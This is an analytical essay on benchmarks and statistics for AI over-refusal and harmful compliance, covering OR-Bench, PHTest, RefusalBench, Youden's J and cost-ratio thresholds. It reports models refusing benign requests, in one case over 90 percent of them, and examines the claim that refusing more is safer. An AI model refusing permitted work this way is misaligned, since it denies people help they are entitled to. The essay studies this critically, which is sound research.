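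Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) designed *OR-Bench* to have harder requests and far more of them. They had a lightly restricted model, Mixtral, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and rewrite each one into five that should be harmless but look harmful. They kept the rewrites that at least two of three other models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) classified as safe.

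When the panel voted against a request, a model without safety training answered it, and the request still went into the set if the panel considered the answer safe. The finished benchmark has 80,000 requests labelled safe and 600 labelled toxic. About 1,000 of the safe requests form a hard subset, each refused by at least three of the largest or newest models.

This method assumes that a majority of three models can recognise a harmless request. Cui and colleagues tested this by comparing the models' majority vote with the judgements of human experts (themselves and other researchers who knew the guidelines well). The majority vote was right 93 percent of the time and the experts 94 percent. However, the vote made the more dangerous mistake more often, passing 16 percent of toxic requests as safe, compared with 8 percent for the experts.

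Few of the generated requests were toxic, so the panel accepted few toxic ones. If 100 out of 1,000 were toxic, the panel would accept 16 of them along with 864 safe ones, and 1.8 percent of the accepted requests would be mislabeled. Cui and colleagues say the real share of toxic requests among those generated was below 10 percent.

The hard subset probably contains a higher share of toxic requests than the full set. It consists of requests that several models refused, and models presumably refuse toxic requests more often than safe ones. If a toxic request that the panel missed were ten times as likely as a safe one to be in the hard subset (an invented figure), about 16 percent of the subset would be toxic. The benchmark would then count some correct refusals as over-refusals.

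Cui and colleagues also tried Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, as a panel member, but dropped it because its votes were too conservative and agreed less with those of the other models. It later refused 91 percent of the hard subset, and they cite its conservative voting to support this result. But the two observations are not independent, because a model with a stricter standard would both vote more conservatively and refuse more often. Neither observation shows that the standard is wrong. A panel that included Claude 3 Opus would have labelled fewer requests safe, which might have lowered the model's over-refusal rate.

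An and colleagues built PHTest, a test set with a separate class for disputed requests. They used a search algorithm that composes a request word by word, looking for fluent text that makes a chosen model moderately likely to refuse. They avoided text that made refusal very likely, because they had noticed that models are usually more likely to refuse harmful requests than harmless ones. They used GPT-4 to remove incoherent results, and people labelled the rest, guided by OpenAI's and Meta's content moderation documents.

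A request is "harmful" in PHTest if the user's intention could not possibly be innocent, and "harmless" if it is innocent in most cases. Everything else is "controversial", including requests that the two companies' documents do not settle. One controversial request could have come from someone trying to speed up office work or from someone writing malware. An and colleagues discarded the harmful requests and kept 2,069 harmless and 1,191 controversial ones.

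An and colleagues argue that refusing a harmless request is a bug, while refusing a controversial one may reflect what the developer wants. Claude 3 Opus refused 21 percent of the harmless requests and 47 percent of the controversial ones. If they had labelled all 3,260 requests harmless, the model's over-refusal rate would have been about 30 percent, and more than half of the refusals counted as errors would have been ones they are willing to accept.

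PHTest's definitions are lopsided. A request that nine out of ten people would make with bad intentions counts as controversial because the tenth might be innocent, yet many evaluators would want a model to refuse it. PHTest therefore measures over-refusal on harmless requests fairly clearly, but a model that refuses a controversial request has not necessarily made a questionable choice.

Later projects have left more of the labelling to models. In one of the instructions used in *EVOREFUSE* (2025), a model has to rewrite a request so that other models will wrongly refuse it. The result "must be harmless", and the model has to explain why it is. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training data rather than a test. A classifier called WildGuard removes generated requests that it classifies as harmful, and a second filter removes those that the target model did not answer. Such methods are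 inexpensive and can produce large datasets, but they pass on whatever standard of harm the labelling model has learned.

### Youden's J

A test set that includes both requests a model should refuse and requests it should answer gives two refusal rates for each model. Researchers often combine them in Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic medicine, by subtracting the second rate from the first.

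If a model refuses 194 of 200 requests that it should refuse and 18 of 200 that it should answer, J is 0.97 − 0.09 = 0.88. A perfect model has a J of 1. A model that refuses everything, refuses nothing or refuses at random has a J of 0. A negative J means that the model refuses requests it should answer at a higher rate than requests it should refuse. J gives the two rates equal weight, which is a value choice.

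Some scores are J in another form. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* records scores for 26 older models, with 150 requests of each kind. A response scores 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise, so the average score is (1 + J)/2. Claude 2.1 scored 0.50, equivalent to a J of 0. Changing one request's label would flip every model's score on that request without any change in the models' behavior.

### RefusalBench

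A benchmark of biology requests shows how much can depend on the labels of a single group of requests. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with computational protein design. The requests form 47 sets of three. Within each set the task is the same and the target protein changes, which gives three risk tiers:

- **Benign:** human proteins that carry no biosecurity warning.
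- **Borderline:** proteins from organisms that laboratories handle under the second-highest level of containment, or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens.
- **Dual-use:** proteins from organisms under special US government controls or the highest level of containment, or proteins that a standard database marks as toxins.

The rule assigns each protein's tier automatically from public databases, so anyone can reproduce the tier and nobody can adjust it after seeing the results. But the rule classifies the protein rather than the request, which relies on the assumption that the danger of helping with a task depends mainly on which protein it involves.

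Weidener and colleagues sent each request to each model five times, with the same short instruction to be a helpful research assistant. Three judge models, from Nvidia, Cohere and AI21, sorted the responses into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no real response. Each response received the category that most judges chose, or the most restrictive one if all three disagreed. For one Nvidia model added later, the researchers used only two judges, from AI21 and Meta, so that one Nvidia model would not grade another.

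The paper defines refusal in three ways. Its main tables match the definition that counts both direct refusals and indirect ones, in which the model deflects the request or answers a changed version of it.

Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that a model plainly should refuse. These are requests for practical help towards an explicitly harmful goal, with no stated defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose. The researchers keep the wording private. A program that searches for refusal phrases graded the responses. In a check on 150 responses to the main requests, its grades matched the judge panel's 97 percent of the time. Eight of the 19 models refused the 15 dangerous requests in at least 95 percent of attempts, while three refused them in only about 1 percent.

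These are the refusal rates for some of the models:

| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Plainly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |

Kimi K2.6 refused 95 percent of all the main requests, and it refused the benign ones almost as often as the dual-use ones. A simple count of refusals would still rank it first for safety.

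To calculate J, an evaluator has to decide which requests a model should refuse. Weidener and colleagues report two answers. In their main analysis, a model should refuse the dual-use requests and answer the benign ones. In the alternative, the 15 plainly dangerous requests replace the dual-use ones. An evaluator could also decide that a model should answer the dual-use requests. The paper does not report that version, but its refusal rates are enough to calculate it:

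| Should refuse | Should answer | J, Claude Opus 4.6 | J, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | Benign | 1.000 − 0.333 = 0.667 | 0.170 − 0.038 = 0.132 |
| Plainly dangerous | Benign | 1.000 − 0.333 = 0.667 | 0.960 − 0.038 = 0.922 |
| Plainly dangerous | Benign and dual-use | 1.000 − 0.667 = 0.333 | 0.960 − 0.104 = 0.856 |

Claude is far ahead in the first row and Gemini in the other two. Weidener and colleagues call a J above 0.6 high discrimination and a J below 0.2 poor discrimination, so Gemini moves from poor to high discrimination even though its responses are the same. The test has only fifteen requests, but the reversal does not depend on a few responses. If Gemini had refused only 80 percent of the dangerous requests, its J in the second row would still be 0.76.

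Dual-use requests could reasonably be labelled either way. Someone developing a treatment or another countermeasure may need to work on the same proteins as someone with harmful aims, and these requests are written as legitimate research. But a model cannot check who is asking, and the harm from one wrong answer could be very large. Weidener and colleagues prefer to count dual-use refusals as correct because telling dual-use requests from benign ones is harder and, they argue, matters more for biosecurity.

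They apply this label inconsistently. They describe J as a measure of how well a model separates "legitimate and dangerous requests", which puts dual-use requests on the dangerous side. In their discussion, however, they criticise Anthropic's models for refusing nearly all borderline and dual-use requests "regardless of legitimate research context", even though refusing dual-use requests raises a model's score. They acknowledge that deciding whether such refusals were warranted would require independent expert labelling, which they did not attempt.

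All five authors work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and write as researchers choosing a model to run automated protein design, where one refusal can stop a whole process. The paper has no statement of interests. A company that relied on such models would benefit if developers made them refuse less often, so readers have reason to check the labels closely. In the authors' favour, their main analysis rewards models for refusing dual-use requests, the opposite of what that interest would suggest.

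Several results hold under both published labellings. Grok 4.20 ranks first, with a J of 0.787 or 0.970 depending on the labelling. Claude Opus 4.7 has a J of 0.234 under both, well below Opus 4.6, because it refused more than twice as many benign requests. It could not offset this by refusing more of the dual-use and plainly dangerous requests, since Opus 4.6 already refused them all. An evaluator who thinks models should refuse dual-use requests could accept these findings, and so could one who has no opinion about such requests.

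The rates describe each model as its company provides it, including any filter. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy in a few standard forms, and all of their refusals on the dangerous set came from a filter. The instruction given to a model can also greatly change how often it refuses. On a subset of the requests, Amazon Nova Pro refused fewer than 1 percent under the usual instruction and 87 percent when told to refuse if in doubt.

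The response categories also don't separate good compromises from harmful help with a disclaimer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview partly complied with 64 percent of the dual-use requests, meaning that it helped but left things out and added warnings. J treats these responses as answers. Judging them would require examining what they contained, which Weidener and colleagues have left to a later study.

### Disagreement among raters

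If people broadly agreed on what is unsafe, evaluators could treat a case like the dual-use tier as an exception. *DICES Dataset* (2023), an early attempt to study disagreement about safety, contains more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations with AI systems. About 1.8 million of the ratings cover 990 conversations, and the other 0.7 million cover the remaining 350. Each person rated several aspects of a conversation, so there were far fewer raters than these totals suggest.

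According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the DICES researchers recruited a demographically balanced group of raters and recorded information such as their gender, race and age. The ratings cover harm, bias, misinformation, politics and safety policy violations. The researchers regarded disagreement as diversity among raters rather than bias to remove.

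The mix of raters can decide a label. Suppose that 40 percent of one group and 80 percent of another consider a certain answer unsafe. A panel of 70 people from the first group and 30 from the second would cast 52 of its 100 votes for "unsafe". A panel of 80 and 20 would cast only 48, so the majority label would be "safe" even though neither group's views had changed. A test set that stored only the majority label would not show how close the vote was.

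Some disagreement is noise from raters who get tired, misread questions or work from unclear instructions. The DICES paper says that separating this noise from sincere differences of belief needs more work. One way to start would be to show raters the same conversation twice. If they often contradict themselves, much of the disagreement is noise, but if each rater is consistent and they still differ from one another, the disagreement is probably sincere.

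DICES is also indirect evidence about refusals. Its raters judged conversations that had already taken place, whereas the label in a refusal test specifies how a model should respond to a request. A person might consider a topic unsafe and still want the model to answer carefully.

### Handling disputed labels

Majority voting works well against random errors. If three raters each make independent mistakes 10 percent of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But if they share a mistaken belief, or a standard that other people reject, adding more raters like them does not help. The models on the OR-Bench panel may well have similar blind spots, since their training data overlaps.

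Experts are better at the factual part of a label. Cui and colleagues found that ordinary human workers labelled requests less accurately than their panel of models did, which they attribute to the workers' lack of specialist knowledge. Someone who knows little biology cannot tell whether an answer about a protein would be dangerous. But the experts in that comparison knew the benchmark's guidelines thoroughly, so their accuracy partly measures how well they applied those guidelines. It does not show that the guidelines draw the line in the right place. A published standard, such as the hazard standard of the industry benchmark AILuminate, at least lets outsiders see where the line is.

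A separate class for controversial requests lets evaluators avoid labeling a request harmless or harmful when informed people disagree about it. In PHTest, however, that class contains 37 percent of the requests, so an evaluator who reports only the other 63 percent leaves out many of the requests that make refusal decisions difficult. Evaluators must also separate controversial requests from both harmless and harmful ones, instead of drawing a single boundary between harmless and harmful. A developer that wanted a lower over-refusal rate could argue that the harmless requests its model refuses are controversial. Evaluators should therefore decide which requests belong in the class before they test any models, and publish its refusal rate alongside the others.

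Reporting results under each labelling shows readers which conclusions depend on the dispute. RefusalBench does this in its full results, but its abstract gives only the J values based on dual-use refusals. Someone who read only the abstract would learn that Grok 4.20 did best but not that the order of Claude and Gemini can reverse. The method becomes unwieldy when there are many disputes. Five groups of contested requests with two possible labels each produce 32 labellings, and an evaluator would have to report the highest and lowest results or pick a few labellings that people actually defend.

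It makes sense to combine these methods. Experts can settle what an answer would enable someone to do, several raters can reduce noise, and evaluators can put the requests still in dispute in a separate class and report how the results change depending on how that class is labelled. If a model passes under every labelling that people seriously defend, nobody has to resolve the dispute. But an evaluator who required a J of at least 0.6 on RefusalBench would have to decide how to label the dual-use requests before saying whether Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had passed.

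## Weighing wrong refusals against harmful answers

Once evaluators have fixed the labels, they can count a model's wrong refusals and its harmful answers. They cannot determine from these counts how many wrong refusals they should accept to prevent one harmful answer, a number called the cost ratio. Setting any threshold, choosing between two models or averaging two error rates implies a cost ratio, as does choosing a cutoff for COMPAS.

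### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a model, or a filter in front of it, estimates that a request is harmful with probability p. Let c_r be the loss from a wrong refusal and c_h the loss from a harmful answer, with zero loss for correct decisions.

1. Refusing is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_r.
2. Answering is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p × c_h.
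3. Refusing is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_r is less than p × c_h.

Rearranging the last line gives the decision rule, which is to refuse when

p > c_r / (c_r + c_h)

If a harmful answer is k = c_h/c_r times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold for refusing is a 1/(1 + k) probability of harm. Conversely, someone who refuses above a threshold t is acting as if k were (1 − t)/t.

| Refuse when the probability of harm exceeds | Implied cost ratio |
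|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

The same rule applies to COMPAS. Under the lowest estimate that Chouldechova cites, a missed reoffender is 2.6 times as serious as a wrong flag, so a county would flag anyone with a risk above 28 percent. At 15 times, it would flag anyone above 6 percent. Even the 28 percent threshold would have Broward County flag the average defendant in the *low* category, where 29 percent of white defendants and 35 percent of black defendants were arrested again. Either ProPublica's cutoff of 5 was far too lenient or the estimates do not describe what people want from a pretrial tool.

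The harm done by wrong refusals and by harmful answers is hard to measure. A wrong refusal often wastes only a minute or two of a user's time, but the minutes add up, and the company running the product is harmed as well. *TWGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting a safety filter to a local linguistic context, reports false positive rates because its developers found in the field that false positives made the product worse for users and raised maintenance costs. Harmful answers range from an insult to a usable recipe for a weapon, so it makes little sense to apply one ratio to every topic. A developer might treat a harmful answer as 9 times as bad as a wrong refusal for insults and 100,000 times as bad for weapons, and would then refuse at a 10 percent chance of harm for insults and at 0.001 percent for weapons.

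If no number of small inconveniences can outweigh one death, as some people would argue, then k is infinite and the threshold is zero. The model would have to refuse every request with any chance of leading to a death, including most questions about kitchen knives. People who hold this principle usually still accept small risks. Someone who lets a model answer when the chance of a fatal result is one in ten thousand, for example, has accepted a k of about 10,000.

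A few engineers aim for zero misses. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two thresholds for the classifiers that screen requests. One maximises Youden's J. The other, called pessimistic, equals the lowest score that the classifier gave to any known harmful request, so the classifier catches all of them. This rule allows any number of wrong refusals to avoid one miss, so it doesn't correspond to any finite weighting of the two errors. The threshold also depends on a single request. If someone mislabelled a harmless question as harmful, and the classifier correctly gave it a very low score, the threshold would drop to that score.

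The decision rule also requires p to be an accurate probability for the requests the model actually receives. Suppose a filter's scores are calibrated on a test set in which half the requests are harmful. The filter gives a score of 0.5 to wording that is equally common in harmful and harmless requests. In a product where 1 percent of requests are harmful, a request with that wording has only a 1 percent chance of being harmful. An operator who keeps the threshold at 0.5 therefore refuses requests with a 1 percent chance of harm, which treats a harmful answer as 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal rather than equally bad.

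### An audit of both errors

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured wrong refusals and harmful answers in 21 open-weight models. They used four test sets, OR-Bench, XSTest, ToxiGen and BOLD. ToxiGen has about 251,000 prompts, half of them toxic, concerning 13 demographic groups. BOLD has 7,201 harmless prompts based on Wikipedia. A judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, classified the more than 7 million responses.

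The audit counts an answer as harmful compliance only if the answer is harmful, so a model that corrects the premise of a toxic prompt instead of refusing has not made an error.

Across the models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.032, where 0 means no linear relation and −1 means a perfect trade-off. Al Hasan and Biswas call this their most fundamental result and conclude that one can learn almost nothing about a model's vulnerability to harmful requests from its refusal rate. The Indian model Airavata-7B refused 41 percent of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and still gave harmful answers to 12 percent of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1 percent.

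These examples show that frequent refusal does not make a model safe, but the correlation is weaker evidence. The full results list 22 models, not 21, and their OR-Bench rates give a correlation of −0.02. Without Airavata, which refused nearly four times as often as any other model, the correlation is −0.38. With so few models, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the data are as compatible with a moderate trade-off as with no trade-off.

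A correlation across models also cannot show what happens when a developer makes one model more cautious. Models differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and this can hide the effect of caution. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a defence that cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B to 5 percent but raised the model's over-refusal rate to 76 percent.

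They also found a likely cause. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models, and these accurately separated ordinary harmless prompts from malicious ones. When they applied the same classifiers to harmless OR-Bench prompts, the prompts looked much like the malicious ones. Training a model to refuse malicious prompts will tend to affect how it handles other prompts that produce similar internal activity.

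Al Hasan and Biswas also had a second judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, grade the responses. The two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, so the choice of judge hardly matters for counting refusals, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On ToxiGen, the Llama judge marked Llama-3.1-8B's answers as harmful for 0.11 percent of the toxic prompts, and the Qwen judge did so for 1.12 percent. The judges differed most over responses that gave partial or indirect help, or help with a warning.

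A manual check did not settle which judge to trust. One of the two researchers read 50 XSTest responses on which the judges had reportedly disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. Those counts are impossible if the judges disagreed on all 50, because nobody could agree with both judges on the same response. Another of their tables shows perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to read.

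They describe model families as having stable habits, with Llama models cautious and Qwen models permissive. Their tests of this did not reach statistical significance (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance). Refusal rates also varied considerably among Llama models, which counts against a stable habit. Llama-3-8B refused 17 percent of the harmless ToxiGen prompts, compared with 7 percent for Llama-2-7B before it and 9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B after it.

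Results varied by demographic group. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12 percent of those that mentioned Latinos. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people least, but their table clearly supports this for only one model, Airavata. It gave harmful answers to 9.0 percent of toxic prompts about mental disability and to between 2.6 and 5.7 percent of those about each of the other groups. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers least often to toxic prompts about mental disability.

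### Choosing between two models

In the OR-Bench results, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12 percent of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.30 percent of the toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26 percent of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 29.71 percent of the toxic ones. Choosing between them requires knowing how bad a harmful answer is relative to a wrong refusal, and what share of requests, q, is harmful.

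Suppose that q is 1 percent. Of 100,000 requests, 99,000 are harmless and 1,000 harmful. If the models behaved as they did on OR-Bench, they would make these errors:

| | Wrong refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11,009 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 257 | 297 |

Choosing Llama means 10,751 more wrong refusals and 294 fewer harmful answers, or about 37 wrong refusals for each harmful answer prevented. Llama is preferable only to someone who thinks that one harmful answer is worse than 37 wrong refusals. In general, the more cautious of two models is preferable when

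k > (1 − q)/q × (difference in over-refusal)/(difference in harmful compliance)

Here the second fraction is 10.86/29.41, or 0.369. The first is 99 when 1 percent of requests are harmful and 999 when 0.1 percent are, which raises the break-even ratio from about 37 to about 369. If 10 percent were harmful, the ratio would be 3.3. Caution is harder to justify when harmful requests are rarer, because it prevents less harm while the model goes on refusing harmless requests. Two people with the same values could therefore choose different models if one runs a homework helper and the other runs a forum that attracts fraudsters.

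OR-Bench has 80,359 harmless prompts but only 655 toxic ones, so Llama's 0.30 percent represents about two answers. This small sample has surprisingly little effect on the break-even ratio at 1 percent, which stays between about 32 and 42 at the ends of the published 95 percent intervals for the two harmful compliance rates. The choice of judge could matter more, since the ratio would be 74 if another judge classified only half of DeepSeek's harmful answers as harmful.

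A larger problem is that Cui and colleagues generated the harmless prompts in OR-Bench to look dangerous, so they don't represent ordinary requests. Suppose that one in 50 harmless requests in a real product resembles them and that neither model ever refuses the other 49. Both over-refusal rates then fall to a fiftieth of their benchmark values, and the break-even ratio falls from 37 to 0.7, at which almost everyone would choose Llama.

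BOLD is still a specialised test, but its prompts are less provocative. Llama-3-8B refused 2.8 percent of them and DeepSeek-R1-7B refused none. Combining these over-refusal rates with the harmful compliance rates from OR-Bench gives a break-even ratio of 9.

Harmful requests in real use may also differ from those in the test. People who want harmful help can rephrase a request until the model complies, so the harmful compliance rate is probably higher with determined users than on a fixed list. The formula's answer applies only to the mix of requests used to measure the rates. A developer choosing between models for a product should use a sample of that product's own requests, which someone would have to label.

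### When no cost ratio is needed

Some comparisons do not depend on values. Qwen-2.5-32B refused 0.17 percent of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and gave no harmful answers to the toxic ones. It did better than Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B on both errors, so no positive weighting of the two errors could justify choosing either of those models on these results. Qwen-2.5-32B dominates 19 of the 21 other models in the table.

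The two exceptions are Mistral-7B (0.04 percent over-refusal and 13.79 percent harmful compliance) and DeepSeek-R1-32B (0.13 and 15.69 percent). Mistral has lower rates of both errors than DeepSeek, so the choice is between Mistral and Qwen. If 1 percent of requests are harmful, Qwen is preferable when one harmful answer is at least as bad as 0.93 wrong refusals. If 0.1 percent are harmful, the threshold is 9.4 wrong refusals. Among the 22 models, only the choice between these two requires a value judgement, and few people would find it difficult.

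Qwen gave zero harmful answers out of 655, but its true rate could be as high as about 0.46 percent, which is above Llama-3-8B's observed 0.30 percent. Al Hasan and Biswas give Qwen's result as 0.00 ± 0.00, but the usual formula for such intervals is unreliable when no harmful answers are observed. Qwen's advantage in harmful compliance is therefore uncertain, though its advantage in over-refusal is not. Even if Qwen's true rate were 0.46 percent and Llama's zero, Llama would be preferable only if one harmful answer were worse than roughly 2,400 wrong refusals, again assuming that 1 percent of requests are harmful.

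A model that dominates another on one test can fail to do so on a different test. On ToxiGen, Qwen-2.5-32B refused 2.58 percent of the harmless prompts and had a harmful compliance rate of 0.00 percent, while DeepSeek-R1-7B had rates of 0.93 and 0.22 percent. Neither dominates the other, and the break-even ratio is about 740. An evaluator should first look for dominated models on every test that matters for the product, since rejecting them narrows the choice without argument.

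### Weights hidden in summary scores

Many evaluators combine wrong refusals and harmful answers into one number. This ranks the models even when none does best on both measures, because the formula sets how much a wrong refusal counts relative to a harmful answer.

The expected cost of a model's errors, per request, is

(1 − q) × over-refusal rate × c_r + q × under-refusal rate × c_h

Youden's J, which weights the two error rates equally, is 1 minus their sum if every answer to a request that the model should refuse counts as harmful. The expected cost weights them equally only when (1 − q) × c_r equals q × c_h, which means that

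k = (1 − q)/q

Ranking models by J gives one harmful answer the same weight as 99 wrong refusals when 1 percent of requests are harmful, and as 999 when 0.1 percent are. Ranking by the average of the two error rates gives the same weights, as does ranking by the average of the two success rates (balanced accuracy).

The equal weights in J are hard to justify, even though they look neutral. An evaluator who ranks models by J for two products, one with ten times the share of harmful requests, is treating a harmful answer as ten times as bad in the product where such requests are rarer, even though a harmful answer does not become worse because fewer people ask for one.

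Overall accuracy, the share of all test requests handled correctly, gives equal weight to each error rather than to each error rate, so it depends on how many harmless and harmful requests the evaluators included. OR-Bench has 123 harmless prompts for every toxic one, so harmful answers barely affect overall accuracy. If 1 percent of requests in use are harmful, using accuracy on OR-Bench means treating a harmful answer as about 0.8 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

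F1 is another common summary. With harmful requests as the positives, it is

F1 = 2 × correct refusals / (all refusals + all harmful requests)

Correct answers to harmless requests do not appear in the formula at all. These are the scores of the two models from the previous comparison, calculated from their OR-Bench rates and counting safe replies to toxic prompts as correct:

| Summary score | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-7B |
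|---|---|---|
| J | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy, OR-Bench's own mix | 89.0% | 99.5% |
| F1, OR-Bench's own mix | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| F1, equal numbers of each kind | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Llama scores higher on J and DeepSeek on accuracy, while their order on F1 depends on the mix of harmless and toxic prompts. Llama's F1 is 0.13 on OR-Bench's own mix, where its 8,936 wrong refusals far outnumber the 653 toxic prompts it handled correctly. Its F1 rises to 0.95 when the test set contains equal numbers of harmless and toxic prompts, although its behaviour on each kind is the same.

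F1 also implies a weight for harmful answers relative to wrong refusals, but that weight depends on how good the system is. Refusing one more request with a probability p of harm adds, on average, 2p to F1's numerator and 1 to its denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the present F1, so a system maximises F1 by refusing whenever p exceeds half of the best F1 it can reach. If the best possible F1 is 0.95, the threshold is 0.475 and a harmful answer counts 1.1 times as much as a wrong refusal. If it is 0.60, the threshold is 0.30 and a harmful answer counts 2.3 times as much. A developer who improves a filter and resets its threshold to maximise F1 will therefore give harmful answers less weight than before, even if the developer's opinion of them hasn't changed. These probabilities reflect the test set's mix of harmful and harmless requests, so the relative weight will differ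 in real use.

All of these scores are arithmetically valid, and J has the advantage that it does not change with the mix. But an evaluator who has a cost ratio can put it directly into the expected-cost formula, and one who doesn't can report the range of ratios over which each model has the lowest expected cost.

*NEXUS* (2026), which presents a safety check for the plans of AI agents, states the weights it gives to unsafe plans, blocked safe plans and other errors. Its developers tried 25 combinations of these weights, and the best thresholds were the same for all of them, because every threshold they tried on the synthetic benchmark caught the same unsafe plans and blocked the same safe ones. On the test portion, the check caught 97 of 103 unsafe plans and blocked 1 of 25 safe ones. The comparison of weights shows little about how much they matter in harder cases, where moving a threshold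 does change what the system blocks.

### Moving one threshold

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, show the choice within a single system. Jev is a model that answers a developer's question with a probability. They used it to estimate whether each request was harmful before the request reached Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The test used 720 prompts labelled harmful (520 from AdvBench and 200 from XSTest) and 250 safe prompts from XSTest.

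They tried different thresholds and a two-threshold design, in which Jev blocked requests scoring at least 0.90 and let through those scoring below 0.30. For scores in between, the language model wrote an answer and Jev checked it before release.

| Setting | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |
| Threshold 0.50 | 17 of 720 (2.4%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |
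| Threshold 0.765 | 33 of 720 (4.6%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |
| Thresholds 0.30 and 0.90, with a check | 40 of 720 (5.6%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |

The last setting is worse than a single threshold of 0.765, which wrongly refuses the same number of safe prompts, answers fewer harmful ones and needs no second check. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found somewhat better settings for the two-threshold design, but the improvement did not clearly carry over to prompts they had set aside.

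Which of the other three settings is best depends on how many wrong refusals someone considers as bad as one harmful answer. If 1 percent of requests are harmful, using no filter is best when that number is below 4, 0.765 is best between 4 and about 300, and 0.50 is best above 300. On the test set, moving from 0.50 to 0.765 avoids 17 wrong refusals and adds 16 harmful answers. These counts are close because almost three quarters of the test prompts are harmful.

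The error counts are a better guide than the threshold of 0.765 to the implied weight of a harmful answer relative to a wrong refusal, because the score is evidently not a probability that applies to ordinary traffic. If it were, the threshold would imply that a harmful answer is less than a third as bad as a wrong refusal, which hardly anyone believes.

The ratio of 300 depends heavily on the choice of harmful prompts. Jev gave AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.98, so moving the threshold let through only two more of them. The harmful XSTest prompts were harder to recognise, and the share answered rose from 7.5 to 14.5 percent. The break-even ratio is 96 with the harmful XSTest prompts alone and about 1,750 with AdvBench alone, though the second figure is based on just those two additional prompts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari note that the test prompts need not represent real traffic.

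A developer could maximise F1 instead of stating how many wrong refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, but would still have to choose which F1 to use. The best threshold for Jev alone was 0.60 when harmful prompts were treated as the positives. The best threshold for the whole system was 0.74 when the F1 for harmful prompts was averaged with the F1 for safe ones. Cognetti and Krishnamachari warn that the two results are answers to different questions.

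A threshold chosen on one set of prompts may also miss its target on another. The researchers chose a threshold that refused at most 10 percent of the safe prompts in 60 percent of the data, but it refused 14 percent of the safe prompts in the rest. The count of harmful answers is also uncertain, because a program counted every response without a refusal phrase as an answer. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that 6 were safe.

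Adding a check as a third option, besides answering and refusing, changes the rule. Suppose that a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, and that a check is always right and only a tenth as bad as a wrong refusal. Answering outright is then best when the probability of harm is below about 1 percent, refusing is best above 90 percent, and checking is best in between. The check in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* was far from perfect, since 6 of the 13 responses it blocked were safe. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses two thresholds, but it lets the model respond first and changes the response only if there is strong evidence against it. This avoids replacing good answers and correct refusals, although someone still has to decide how strong the evidence must be.

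### Error rates in system cards

When AI companies release a major model, they publish a system card, a long document that describes their tests of the model. Anthropic reports both wrong refusals and harmful answers in its recent cards. The summaries describe much of this in words rather than numbers, which makes it difficult for a reader to work out a break-even ratio.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports both kinds of error in a summary paragraph headed "Safeguards and harmlessness". It first reports that the model rarely refused benign requests, then that its rate of harmless responses was slightly lower than that of Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 used the opposite order, reporting high rates of harmless responses and then over-refusal rates among the lowest of any recent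 model. Reporting both errors, as these summaries do, is better practice than reporting a refusal rate alone.

Some of the comparisons are clear trade-offs. In tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more requests that it should have answered. Opus 5.5, tested without the extra safeguards used in the released product, helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison but refused malicious requests least often. In both cases, whether the newer model is an improvement depends on how much worse the reader considers a harmful answer than a wrong refusal, and on how many of the requests are malicious.

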